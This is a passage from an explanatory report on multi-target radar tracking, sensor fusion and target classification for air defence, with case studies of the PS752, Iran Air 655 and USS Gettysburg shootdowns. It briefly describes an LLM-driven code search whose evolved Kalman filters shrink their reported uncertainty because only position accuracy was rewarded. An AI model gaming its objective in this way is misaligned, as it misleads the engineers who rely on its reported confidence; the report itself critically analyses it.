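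Random-finite-set filters treat the number of targets as unknown too. In the main versions, every possible target has a probability of existing, which rises when the software finds a matching detection and falls when it doesn't. A single probability model covers arrivals, departures, missed detections and clutter. The most accurate versions still have to keep and prune a list of associations. The simplest, probability hypothesis density (PHD) filters, skip association and are less accurate. In *Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixture filter with general target-generated measurements and arbitrary clutter* (2022), the standard PHD filter had errors of about 9 to 10 across the clutter settings, while a Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixture (PMBM) filter, which keeps associations, had errors of 5 to 6.

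All the probabilistic methods need someone to supply certain figures, chiefly the clutter rate and the chance of detecting a real target. *Multiple Object Tracking in Unknown Backgrounds with Labeled Random Finite Sets* (2017) warns that large mismatches in these figures inevitably lead to wrong estimates, and that values chosen from training data may not suit later scans. The paper's method estimates the figures during tracking, which works if the background changes slowly compared with the rate of new measurements. A sudden squall might change the background too quickly for this method.

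Most of these methods also assume that a target produces at most one detection per scan. A large ship can produce several, and the extra detections are another source of duplicate tracks.

### Confirming a new track

*3D Localization and Tracking Methods for Multi-Platform Radar Networks* (2023) points out that a detection that matches no existing track isn't necessarily a false alarm, because it may come from a target that has just entered the sensor's view. Many trackers therefore open a tentative track for each unmatched detection and wait for more evidence before reporting the track.

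Suppose the software confirms a tentative track if at least two of the next three scans also put a detection in its gate. Take a tentative track that began with a false alarm, and let *p* be the chance that another false detection lands in the gate on any one scan. The chance of confirming this false start is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

At *p* = 0.05, 0.7% of false starts are confirmed as tracks. At *p* = 0.15, 6.1% are, more than eight times as many. If clutter has tripled the false detections in the gate, it has probably tripled the number of false starts too, so false tracks rise about 25-fold. An increase in false alarms that looks manageable on the detector's output can therefore fill the operators' display with false tracks. A radar with 100 false starts a minute would confirm a false track about every 80 seconds before the increase. Afterward, it would have 300 false starts a minute and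 confirm about 18 of them as tracks.

A stricter rule removes more false tracks but makes prompt confirmation of real targets less likely. If all three scans must give a detection, only 0.3% of false starts survive, even at *p* = 0.15. But the chance of prompt confirmation falls from 97% to 73% for a real target that the radar detects 90% of the time, and from 65% to 22% for a faint one that it detects 60% of the time. Confirmation also takes time. If the radar scans every four seconds, two more detections take at least eight seconds, in which the cruise missile of the earlier example flies two kilometres.

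The formula also assumes that false alarms are independent from scan to scan, but many are not, because sea spikes can last for several scans and wind turbines stay in place. If a false detection has a 50% chance of recurring on each scan, half of the false starts pass the two-of-three test. In the sea-clutter tests described earlier, Sweeney and colleagues set the starting probability of each new track in proportion to their learned detector's confidence, up to a maximum of 4%, so that high-confidence detections became tracks sooner. If a detector wrongly gave high confidence to some kind of clutter, false tracks would also form sooner.

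Trackers also need a rule for deleting tracks. Suppose the software drops a track after three misses in a row. If each scan has a 90% chance of detecting the target, the chance of missing it on any particular three scans in a row is 0.1%. If the detection chance is 60%, that rises to 6.4%, and a faint target's track will break repeatedly.

### Measuring a tracker's errors

Position error alone is a poor measure of a tracker, because it leaves out the targets that the tracker missed and the ones it made up. Researchers mostly use two combined measures, OSPA (optimal sub-pattern assignment) and GOSPA, a generalized version. Both pair up the estimated and real targets in the way that gives the lowest total error, and add a penalty for whatever remains unpaired. In its simplest form, GOSPA is

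total distance between the pairs + (*c*/2) × (missed targets + false targets),

where *c* is a cutoff distance that the researchers choose. Suppose there are three aircraft and *c* is 10 metres. A tracker places two of them 1 and 2 metres from their true positions, misses the third and reports one that doesn't exist. Its score is 1 + 2 + 5 + 5 = 13. OSPA averages the error over the number of targets and doesn't separate misses from false targets, so GOSPA is more useful for studying false tracks.

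Neither measure penalizes two tracks for swapping aircraft, because the positions on each scan are as accurate as before. T-GOSPA, a variant for whole trajectories, adds a penalty each time a track switches targets. The standard measures also penalize missed and false targets equally. An air defence commander probably would not, so a lower score does not by itself make one tracker better for missile defence than another.

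### Learned filters for a single target

Some learned trackers keep the Kalman filter and replace one part of it. The best known, KalmanNet, still predicts with a motion equation and corrects the estimate by the gain times the gap between measurement and prediction. But a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory, computes the gain. The network's inputs are recent differences, such as that gap and the change between the last two measurements. To train it, engineers run the filter along tracks with known true positions and adjust the network to reduce the squared error. They no longer have to supply the noise variances, but the original KalmanNet doesn't compute a covariance, which the software needs to draw gates.

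Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IMMNet*, extend this approach for manoeuvring targets. They replace each filter in an IMM with a KalmanNet, one each for steady flight, acceleration and turns in either direction. A transformer sets the weights based on the recent trajectory. They report better accuracy than existing algorithms in simulations with one target and no clutter.

Comparisons between neural filters and Kalman filters can mislead when only the neural filter is optimized. Greenberg and colleagues built a neural filter for simulated Doppler radar that clearly beat a standard Kalman filter. But they had trained the network to minimize position error, while setting the Kalman filter's variances in the traditional way, by estimating the noise. When they tuned those variances by the same kind of training, the Kalman filter beat the network in tests that included targets with accelerations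 outside the training range. They list ten earlier studies with the same flaw, in which the network's added value can't be judged.

*The Kalman Evolve* (Saketos and Xiao, 2026) repeated the radar comparison with KalmanNet. On the most realistic set of trajectories, with turns and changes of speed, the raw measurements had an error of 186. KalmanNet reduced it to 151, an untuned Kalman filter to 102 and a tuned one to 96. KalmanNet beat the untuned filter only on the simplest set, and never beat the tuned one.

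In Saketos and Xiao's own method, a large language model writes variations on the Kalman filter's code, and a search program keeps those with the lowest error. The best version had an error of 84 on the realistic set, 12% lower than the tuned filter, and engineers can read its code. The two published examples also shrink the covariance, which is the filter's reported uncertainty, by 15% or 20% after each update. The search rewarded only accurate positions, so nothing kept the reported uncertainty in line with the real errors. A system that used such a filter would need a separate check before it relied on the gates.

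Tests on real radar give similar results. In *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation*, Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024) trained KalmanNet on about 5,000 sequences of car-radar data and tested it on two drives from outside that dataset. The tracked car, which carried precise positioning equipment, drove figures of eight in one test and ahead of the radar car in the other. They compared KalmanNet with an IMM filter they had not tuned.

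| Drive and filter | Position error (m) | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight, KalmanNet | 1.23 | 2.98 |
| Figure of eight, IMM | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| Following, KalmanNet | 0.92 | 1.59 |
| Following, IMM | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The position errors are similar, but KalmanNet's velocity errors are two to three times larger, and a tracker needs velocity to predict a target's next position. In the figure of eight, both filters understated their uncertainty, and KalmanNet's figures varied much more. Two drives are a small sample, but the IMM did no worse than KalmanNet even though it was untuned.

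*Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a better network from the same group, with separate components for each type of sensor, information about the kind of object, and an output for the covariance. On a large public driving dataset, its average position errors were about half those of the better of two conventional filters. Neither filter was intensively tuned, so Greenberg's objection applies here too. The errors should have fallen within the range implied by the covariance 90% of the time, but they did so 60% of the time for the new network, and 37% and 34% for the conventional filters. The network's reported uncertainty was usually larger than necessary, but in a minority of cases it was far too small.

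Learned filters sometimes cope well with unfamiliar noise. In *Motion Estimation for Multi-Object Tracking using KalmanNet with Semantic-Independent Encoding* (2025), several of them beat a Kalman filter when the test noise differed from the training noise, though the Kalman filter's settings were fixed and equally outdated. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) reports accuracy close to the best possible under changed measurement noise, but its learned covariances did not always match the actual errors, a problem that an engineer watching only the position error would have missed.

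### Learned trackers for many targets

Other networks also take over data association, and these have done better against conventional methods. Pinto, Hess and colleagues (2022), in *Can Deep Learning be Applied to Model-Based Multi-Object Tracking?*, fed a transformer all detections from a window of recent scans. It returned a list of possible targets, each with a position, a velocity, an uncertainty and a probability of existing. They trained it for about four days on each of four simulated tasks and compared it with two random-finite-set filters that had the correct motion and sensor models.

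On the simplest task, the transformer and the PMBM filter had nearly equal GOSPA scores of 3.46 and 3.44 (lower is better). The transformer did better on the other three, which had more difficult associations, a less linear sensor or both. On the hardest task, it scored 22.8 and PMBM scored 26.7. With that task's penalty of 5 per error, the scores work out to about 2.7 missed targets per scene for the transformer and 4.9 for PMBM. Pinto and colleagues attribute the conventional filters' misses largely to the pruning that keeps their computation manageable. Even with pruning, PMBM took 310 seconds per sequence on that task and the transformer took 0.06, although the hardware and software were too different for a fair comparison.

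In the hardest task, the transformer also reported about one false target in every nine scenes, while PMBM reported one in every few hundred. This difference is hard to see in the GOSPA score because missed targets add more to it than false ones. Pinto and colleagues used a second measure that also accounts for the stated uncertainty, and PMBM scored better on it in the two tasks with the more linear sensor. These could be reasons to prefer PMBM, the conventional filter, in a network that has few interceptors or fires without human review.

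*Causal Neural Set Filtering for Online Multi-Target Tracking* (Liu and Dai, September 2026) combines the two approaches. Earlier transformers reprocess a window of old detections on each scan. This one reads only the newest detections and carries past information forward in the tracks, each of which has a position, velocity, covariance, probability of existing and learned memory. The network scores every pairing of track and detection, and a balancing step turns the scores into probabilities. These add up to one for each track, including the probability that it was missed, and for each detection, including the probability that it belongs to no track. The software then computes a Kalman-style update with a small learned correction for every pairing and averages the results much as JPDA does.

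Liu and Dai trained the network on simulated trajectories and tested it on 150 new ones from the same three settings. The easiest setting has five false detections per scan, a 95% chance of detecting each target and no measurement error. The hardest has 15 false detections per scan, an 85% chance of detecting each target and some measurement error. The table gives errors averaged over all three settings, and processing times on a single processor thread.

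| Tracker | GOSPA | T-GOSPA | Milliseconds per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHT | 1.59 | 1.68 | 89 |
| δ-GLMB (random finite set) | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1,615 |
| PMBM (random finite set) | 1.07 | 1.18 | 81 |
| Track-MT3 (earlier transformer) | 1.09 | 1.44 | 117 |
| Causal neural set filter | 0.88 | 1.00 | 31 |

The simulated scans are 100 milliseconds apart, so on this processor the earlier transformer would fall behind and the new one would keep up. The older network matches the random-finite-set filters on GOSPA but does worse on T-GOSPA, which suggests it loses or swaps identities more often.

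An experiment by Liu and Dai shows how much the old rules of association still matter. When they removed the requirement that each detection's probabilities add up to one, the penalty for false targets in the hardest setting rose from 0.25 to 1.33. Each false target adds 1 to the penalty, so these figures are also the average number of false targets per scan. Several tracks could now be assigned the same detection, which probably produced duplicates. Even the full version averaged about one false target every four scans, so its tracks would need further filtering before anyone fired on them.

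The conventional trackers in this test had the true noise, clutter and detection figures, which favoured them. But they could keep only a limited number of explanations, eight for MHT and at most 25 for PMBM, whereas Pinto and colleagues had allowed up to 200. Looser limits might have narrowed the gap in accuracy but would have taken more computing time. Liu and Dai say a weakness of their own design is that it compresses a long period of ambiguity into a single estimate per track. MHT, by contrast, can keep two explanations open until the targets separate.

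Neither multi-target study tested its network on kinds of motion or clutter absent from its training data. If the clutter rate doubles, engineers can change that setting in a PMBM filter, but a network that wasn't trained on such clutter may need retraining and retesting. Well-tuned conventional trackers also remain the better choice for following one well-separated target. Learned trackers have their clearest advantage in crowded scenes, where pruning makes conventional methods lose real targets. A mass missile attack would be such a scene, but it is also where defenders have the least real training data.

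## Combining sensors: misalignment, mismatched tracks and double counting

Several networked radars may follow the same missile at once, each with its own errors. Designers have to decide whether the sensors should send each other every raw measurement or only the tracks that each sensor's software has built from its measurements.

### Sharing measurements or sharing tracks

In the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), each ship or aircraft transmits its radar's unfiltered measurements of range, bearing and elevation. Computers on every unit then combine the measurements into composite tracks, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. All the units run the same calculation on the same data, so they should arrive at the same picture.

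*The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), by staff of the Johns Hopkins laboratory that conceived the system, describes 1994 trials with five ships. In one, the cruiser USS Anzio fired at a drone and guided its missile with another cruiser's radar data. That target was fairly easy, but the laboratory says the missiles also got close enough to destroy their targets in almost all of the harder tests.

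Older data links such as Link 16 share tracks. The units agree on which of them has the best track of an object, and only that unit reports it (Bath, 2002, *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*). The other units can use the reported track or their own, but they do not combine the two. More ambitious designs transmit several tracks of the same object and fuse them.

Bath, who led the group that developed CEC's algorithms, argues that it is usually better to share measurements rather than tracks. When a target turns, its track lags behind it, and the lag grows with the square of the time between updates. Pooling the measurements of two identical radars halves that time and cuts the lag to a quarter. If each radar builds its own track instead, fusing the tracks halves the variance due to random errors but doesn't reduce the lag. The advantage of sharing measurements largely disappears for a warhead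 coasting above the atmosphere, because it doesn't manoeuvre.

Measurements also need shorter messages than tracks. A three-dimensional measurement with its uncertainty takes six numbers, whereas a track with its full covariance and possible lags takes 33. A network that shares tracks therefore has to send them less often or describe their uncertainty more crudely.

Pooling measurements also helps with data association. A slowly updating airborne radar has a large region of uncertainty around each track, and another aircraft can easily stray into it. Bath estimates that matching that radar's detections to a track that a faster radar also feeds can cut the chance of a track swap by a factor of ten or more.

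The disadvantage of pooling is that one unit's mistakes enter everyone's tracks. CEC's developers found that a false-track rate one ship could tolerate was often too high for the network, and they added processing to reduce it. Misaligned radars also spoil pooled tracks, whereas a track from a single radar is at least self-consistent. Bath therefore prefers to build separate tracks and match them afterwards if the radars detect the target reliably and the misalignment exceeds the track's uncertainty.

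By 2018, the Navy and Marine Corps had CEC on more than 140 ships, aircraft and land vehicles, according to the preface to a reprint of Bath's article. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Modernized Selected Acquisition Report (MSAR)* for the programme gives a planned total of 380 units at the end of 2023. It still lists interoperability with other systems as a technical risk, as the department did in 1995. Risks recorded in 2019 included a shortfall in "track file concurrence", which presumably means how well the units' track lists agree.

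### Misalignment

Before a network can combine data, it needs registration, which CEC's engineers call gridlock. Errors in the direction an antenna points do the most damage at long range. If a radar's north reference is wrong by one degree, a target 200 kilometres away appears in the wrong place by

200 km × tan 1° ≈ 3.5 km.

A well-aligned radar elsewhere would put the same aircraft in its true position, and the network could show two aircraft.

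Taking more measurements does not remove the misalignment error. Suppose each bearing also has a random error of 0.1 degrees, which is about 350 metres at that range. Averaging 100 measurements of a steady target reduces the random error to 35 metres, which the software reports as its uncertainty. The estimate is still 3.5 kilometres off, a hundred times the reported uncertainty.

Software can estimate a misalignment by comparing where two radars place the same aircraft. A pointing error shifts the reported positions of distant aircraft more than near ones, while an error in the radar's own position shifts them all equally, so the software can tell the two apart if the aircraft are well spread out. But measuring the misalignment requires matching the two radars' tracks, and matching the tracks depends on the alignment. If several missiles fly in a line about 3.5 kilometres apart, the software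 could match one radar's track of each missile to the other radar's track of its neighbour and calculate a wrong alignment that fits almost perfectly. Airliners provide an independent check because they broadcast their own positions.

A much larger misalignment contributed to an Iranian air defence unit shooting down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 on 8 January 2020, about three minutes after it took off from Tehran. All 176 people on board were killed. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its forces were expecting retaliation. According to *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), by Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, the crew of a mobile missile launcher had moved it and failed to realign it with north, which caused an error of 107 degrees. Iran's final report in 2021 put the error at 105 degrees.

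The airliner was southeast of the launcher, at a bearing of 143 degrees. The operator's display showed it at 250 degrees, approaching Tehran from the southwest. He tried to report the target to the coordination centre 25 seconds after detecting it, but the message did not get through. He fired 20 seconds later, although his instructions did not allow him to fire without an answer. He fired a second missile half a minute after the first. The centre had cleared the flight for departure about 20 minutes earlier. Janes (2020) suggests that the centre's staff might have recognized the alignment error if they had received the message.

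The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* accepts that the launcher was probably misaligned but concludes that this alone should not have led to the shootdown. Misalignment changes the direction in which a target appears, but not its speed or vertical movement, so the operator should still have been able to distinguish a climbing airliner from an incoming cruise missile. Nine other flights had left the airport earlier that day, four of them after Iran says the crew moved the launcher. The Canadian team reasons that these flights would also have appeared in the wrong direction, giving commanders several chances to catch the mistake. Iran responds that the launcher was on standby until five minutes before flight 752 took off. The Canadian team finds that hard to believe during such a high alert, but only Iran has full access to the evidence.

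The airliner was broadcasting its position normally, so anyone who compared those broadcasts with the launcher's tracks could have seen an error of more than 100 degrees using that aircraft alone. An error of one degree would be much less obvious on a display.

### Matching tracks from different sensors

Once the sensors are aligned, the network has to decide which of their tracks represent the same object, a task called track-to-track association. A common test compares the distance between two tracks with the distance that their uncertainties would explain. In one dimension, for positions *x*₁ and *x*₂ with variances *P*₁ and *P*₂, and assuming that their errors are independent, the test calculates

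*d*² = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² / (*P*₁ + *P*₂).

If the tracks are 30 metres apart and each has a variance of 100 square metres, *d*² is 900/200, or 4.5. This is below a limit of 9 (three standard deviations), so the software treats them as the same object. A misalignment of 3.5 kilometres would raise *d*² to about 61,000, and the software would keep two tracks for one aircraft. Engineers could loosen the limit to allow for this misalignment, but the software might then match any two aircraft within 3.5 kilometres of each other.

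Bath describes what these mistakes can do in combat. Duplicate tracks can lead crews to fire two salvos at one target. They also make operators distrust the display, because they often know from other sources that only one aircraft is there. A swap is worse, because if a hostile track and a friendly one exchange detections after the crew has identified them, each aircraft gets the other's label. The crew then fires at the friendly aircraft and leaves the attacker alone.

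Matching is harder still when the sensors measure different things. Radar gives a position, but passive sonar gives only a bearing, which fits every object in that direction. At 100 kilometres, a bearing accurate to within one degree either way covers a strip 3.5 kilometres wide. Sound from that distance is also more than a minute old when it arrives.

An infrared satellite gives only a line of sight. If the software assumes an object is at sea level when it is an aircraft at 10 kilometres, viewed at 45 degrees, the calculated horizontal position is 10 kilometres off. A better approach is to predict the bearing or line of sight that the radar's track should produce and compare it with the measurement. This avoids guessing the distance, but a match shows only that the tracked object lies somewhere along the line.

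Crossing the bearing lines from two sensors gives a position, but it can also produce false ones. If two sonars each hear three ships, their bearings can cross at nine points, only three of which are ships. Ten ships can produce 100 crossings, 90 of them false. Data from a third sonar can remove most of the false crossings, because its bearings should pass through the real positions.

The sensors also have few features in common that could confirm a match. Sonar records engine tones, the satellite records heat and radar records echo strength. They may even be detecting different objects. In the submarine-launched missile example, the hydrophones detect the submarine but the radar tracks the missile. The network should record that the missile came from the submarine, but keep the two as separate tracks.

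Even when the software matches tracks correctly, people can confuse them if track numbers change. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship had first numbered the airliner's track 4474, while another American ship had numbered it 4131. When the data link matched the two tracks, it kept 4131, and the network later reused 4474 for a different aircraft. Later analysts have suggested that when the captain asked about 4474, his crew gave him the altitude of that other aircraft, which was descending. This could explain why he heard that the airliner was descending when the ship's own recordings showed it climbing. The Navy's investigation put more weight on stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

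### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighter jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea and destroyed one. The Navy published its investigation nearly a year later.

CEC treats IFF replies as another kind of measurement and attaches them to its composite tracks. If the software fails to attach a reply, the track can have a precise position but no sign that the aircraft is friendly. Several of Gettysburg's crew told investigators that the ship had frequent IFF trouble. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes their list of intermittent faults, including IFF "not correlating with CEC" and stale IFF data.

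Aircraft report their own position and identity over Link 16, which should have given the ship another way to recognize the jets. But the link had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days, and according to Task & Purpose, the ship's system for handling those reports also had a deficiency.

The ship had also had little practice with the rest of the carrier's group and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but did not help plan the strikes that the carrier launched against the Houthis in Yemen on the evening of 21 December. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 failed about an hour after the launch and was down for about three hours, but was working again more than two hours before the shootdown. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike aircraft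 to defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain told investigators that this change had surprised him.

Gettysburg had also reduced the coverage of its main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having problems with its own radar. While the jets were on their way back, a new shift took over in the ship's combat information centre, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. Observers on the ship believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew tagged the two jets "unknown", then identified the first as an anti-ship cruise missile.

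Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute. The first destroyed an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft, and its two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet whose pilot was trying to outrun the missile. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain did not order a halt for almost five minutes.

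The investigators held Gettysburg's commanding officer responsible. They found that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that he understood the situation poorly, that his team could not help him regain an accurate picture of it, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

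The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion, and does not mention the equipment. But a Navy officer said at a press briefing that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board" and that contractors were correcting the software. The Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown fixing its Aegis combat system, which controls the cruiser's weapons.

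These explanations are compatible. A working IFF connection would probably have marked the jets as friendly, and without one the crew had to rely on other evidence, which they misread. They also did not know how little the missing label meant. A track without an IFF label may belong to an aircraft that did not answer, or to a friendly one whose answer the software lost. Operators can't tell which unless the display warns them that IFF is failing.

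### Double counting

Even with aligned sensors and correctly matched tracks, a network can overstate its accuracy by counting the same information twice. Suppose ship A estimates a missile's position with a variance of 100 square metres and sends the estimate to ship C. Ship B also receives the estimate and relays it to C. If C's software treats the two copies as independent, it adds their information, which is one divided by the variance:

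1/*P* = 1/100 + 1/100, so *P* = 50.

The reported standard deviation falls from 10 metres to 7, although C has received no new information. If two ships keep fusing each other's tracks, the reported variance halves each time. After ten exchanges it is about 0.1 square metres, which is a reported standard deviation of about 30 centimetres. The tracker then starts to reject real detections, like the overconfident filter described earlier.

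A network that shares raw measurements can label each one and count it once. This is harder when it shares tracks, because a track does not show which measurements went into it. Errors in different tracks can also be correlated even when no data has been relayed between trackers. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists shared starting assumptions, overlapping observations and common motion models as causes. For example, two trackers that both assume straight flight will lag in the same direction when the target turns.

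If two estimates each have a variance of 100 and their errors have a correlation *ρ*, their average has a variance of

100 × (1 + *ρ*)/2.

The result is 50 if the errors are independent, 75 if *ρ* is 0.5 and 100 if one estimate is a copy of the other. The network seldom has a value for *ρ*.

Covariance intersection, which Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1996, gives a safe answer without it. The method takes a weighted average of the two estimates' information instead of adding it. For a weight *ω* between 0 and 1,

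1/*P* = *ω*/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*P*₂

*x* = *P* × [*ω**x*₁/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)*x*₂/*P*₂].

For the two copies, 1/*P* = *ω*/100 + (1 − *ω*)/100 = 1/100, so the variance stays at 100 whatever the weight.

To show that the method is safe for any correlation, consider the worst case, in which the two errors always push in the same direction. The standard deviation of the combined error is then

*P* × [*ω*/√*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/√*P*₂].

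Squaring this gives the worst possible variance. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so that variance is at most

*P*² × [*ω*/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*P*₂] = *P*² × 1/*P* = *P*.

The true variance therefore cannot exceed the reported one, as long as *P*₁ and *P*₂ were not too small. The same result holds in several dimensions, with matrices in place of the variances.

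This safety makes the method less precise. If the two estimates are independent, their average has a variance of 50, but covariance intersection still gives 100. With ten independent estimates, the true variance could be 10, and the calculated standard deviation would be about three times too large. *State Estimation* explains that the method treats all the data as fully correlated and cannot use any independent information. A variance that is too large widens the gates and lets in more clutter.

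In one dimension, the best weighting uses only the more accurate estimate. Covariance intersection is more useful when sensors are accurate in different directions. Suppose one radar has a variance of 100 square metres from north to south and 10,000 from east to west, and a second radar has the reverse. If their errors are independent, ordinary fusion gives a variance of 99 in each direction. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives 198, which is a standard deviation of 14 metres instead of 10, but still far below the 100 metres that each radar has in its weaker direction.

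*Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) simulated drone tracking with increasingly correlated errors between tracks. As the correlation rose, fusion that assumed independent errors became more overconfident. Covariance intersection avoided this, but so did simply averaging the tracks and their covariances. A method given the true correlation stayed close to the correct uncertainty throughout.

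Measuring the correlation when possible is therefore worthwhile, as *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) also notes. Another option is split covariance intersection, which *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) analyses. This method separates the part of each error that is known to be independent and applies the cautious rule only to the rest. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends that sensors exchange the gaps between their measurements and predictions where they can, because these are closer to independent than finished tracks are. It also advises engineers to keep running the normalized innovation squared check, since a persistent failure may reveal an overlooked correlation or timing error.

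### What learned fusion adds

Learned models can combine sensor data before applying a detection threshold to each sensor's data. Newman and Mitzel (2013) argue for fusing data as close to the raw feed as possible, because later processing discards information. For example, two sensors might each receive a signal from a target at three times the standard deviation of the noise. With the threshold of 4.75 standard deviations used earlier for one false alarm in a million, each sensor detects the target only 4% of the time. If the software adds the two signals before applying the threshold, the noise partly cancels and the combined signal is 4.2 times the standard deviation of the combined noise. The chance of detection rises to about 30% at the same false-alarm rate.

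Simple addition works when the two signals are alike. A model could learn to combine unlike data, such as a radar map and an infrared image, from examples in which the target's position is known. But the gain from combining them depends on registration, which means matching the parts of each sensor's data that cover the same place. If the data were misaligned by one cell, the software would add one sensor's target to the other's empty background.

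Some of the recent evidence for learned fusion comes from cars. In a 2026 driving test, a network built by Mehrfard and colleagues beat two conventional filters. However, a car's sensors sit close together on a rigid frame, and engineers can align them in a workshop. The test is therefore weak evidence that learned fusion would work across ships and satellites, which move independently and may be observing different objects.

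Some new systems still use a written rule to fuse data. The drones in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* share estimated positions, check whether those positions refer to the same object and then combine them using covariance intersection, a rule that engineers can verify more easily than a trained network.

The investigations into the shootdowns of flight 752, flight 655 and the American jet describe a misaligned launcher, faulty IFF and data links, missed messages and human misjudgement. Learned models did not cause these shootdowns, but a learned model further along the chain would depend on the same data. A model that classified flight 752 from the misaligned launcher's data would have received the wrong direction of approach but a roughly correct speed. A model that classified the jets near Gettysburg might have received tracks with no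 IFF reply, and if it had been trained to treat a missing reply as a sign of hostility, the fault would have raised their threat scores.

Learned trackers can also degrade fusion by reporting too small a variance, as the network in the driving test sometimes did. Suppose a learned tracker reports a variance of 100 when the true figure is 900, and a conventional tracker correctly reports 400. In one dimension, covariance intersection with the weight chosen to minimize the reported variance keeps only the learned track, still with a variance of 100. Engineers can multiply the learned tracker's reported variance by a correction factor measured in trials, but that factor may be wrong in conditions the trials did not cover.

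## Deciding what an object is, and how far to believe the model's confidence

A fused track gives an object's position and motion, but a commander also has to know what the object is. Most objects sensors detect in the air and at sea are harmless, so the software that labels tracks has to find the few hostile objects among many airliners, birds, merchant ships and friendly drones.

### From a signature to a score

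A classifier works from measurements that differ between kinds of object. On radar, these include speed, height, how sharply the object turns, and the flicker that propellers or rotor blades add to the echo. For ship noise, Li and colleagues list steady tones, rhythmic changes in loudness and machinery sounds. A learned classifier often receives the whole radar image or sound clip and learns its own features during training.

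The last layer of the network produces a raw score for each label on a fixed list. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores *z* into positive numbers that add up to one:

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + …).

Suppose a track's raw scores are 6 for "cruise missile", 1 for "airliner" and 0 for "bird". The exponentials are about 403, 2.7 and 1, so the final score for "cruise missile" is 403/407, or 0.99.

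This calculation doesn't check how often the classifier is right when it produces a 0.99. Training usually minimizes log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*) over the training examples, where *p* is the score the network gives the correct label. Even after the network labels nearly every example correctly, it can reduce the log-loss further by making its raw scores larger, which pushes the highest final score towards one. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that neural networks are frequently overconfident.

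Networks that identify ships by their noise can be much less accurate on new recordings than on their training data. Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, rebuilt an earlier network and trained it on DeepShip, which contains 609 recordings of cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs. The network correctly labelled 99.5% of its training clips, but only 62% of clips from recordings it had not trained on. If it had learned to give its training clips confidence scores near one, it probably gave many of the new clips high scores too, even though it mislabelled more than a third of them.

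Because the scores must add up to one, the fixed list also means that an unfamiliar object still gets a listed label, sometimes with a high score. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested a network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. For a few types, the network had no training images taken within 45 degrees of the test angle, but it had images of the other types at that angle. It labelled only 9% of the test images of those few types correctly and assigned most of the rest to types with training images at that angle. When it had no training images of any type at the test angle, accuracy was 22%.

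A high score can also come from the wrong evidence. On MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles, Shaya's network was 99.1% accurate. With the vehicle blanked out of every training and test image, it was still 73.3% accurate, whereas guessing would give 10%. The ground around each vehicle is similar in the training and test images, so the network could use it to identify the vehicle.

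### Measuring calibration

A well-calibrated classifier is right about 90% of the time on tracks it scores at about 0.9. To check calibration, engineers run the classifier on tracks whose identity they know, group the results by score and compare each group's average score with its share of correct labels. The table shows invented results for 1,000 tracks.

| Score of the chosen label | Tracks | Average score | Correct labels | Gap |
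|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.70 | 100 | 0.60 | 58 (58%) | 0.02 |
| 0.70–0.90 | 200 | 0.80 | 146 (73%) | 0.07 |
| 0.90–0.98 | 300 | 0.95 | 255 (85%) | 0.10 |
| Above 0.98 | 400 | 0.99 | 364 (91%) | 0.08 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of tracks in each group:

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.078.

This classifier is overconfident by about 8 percentage points. The bottom row matters most for a weapon because a system would act most readily on those tracks. An average score of 0.99 implies 4 wrong labels in 400, but the classifier made 36.

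A single ECE figure can mislead. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) points out that sorting scores into groups distorts the result. Errors for different kinds of object can also cancel out. If 350 of the 400 tracks in the bottom row were airliners with correct labels, only 14 of the other 50 labels would be right. A classifier with a low ECE can also be useless. If one track in 10,000 is hostile, a program that scores every track 0.9999 for "harmless" is perfectly calibrated but never identifies a hostile track. Log-loss is a better check here because it also rewards a model for telling the classes apart.

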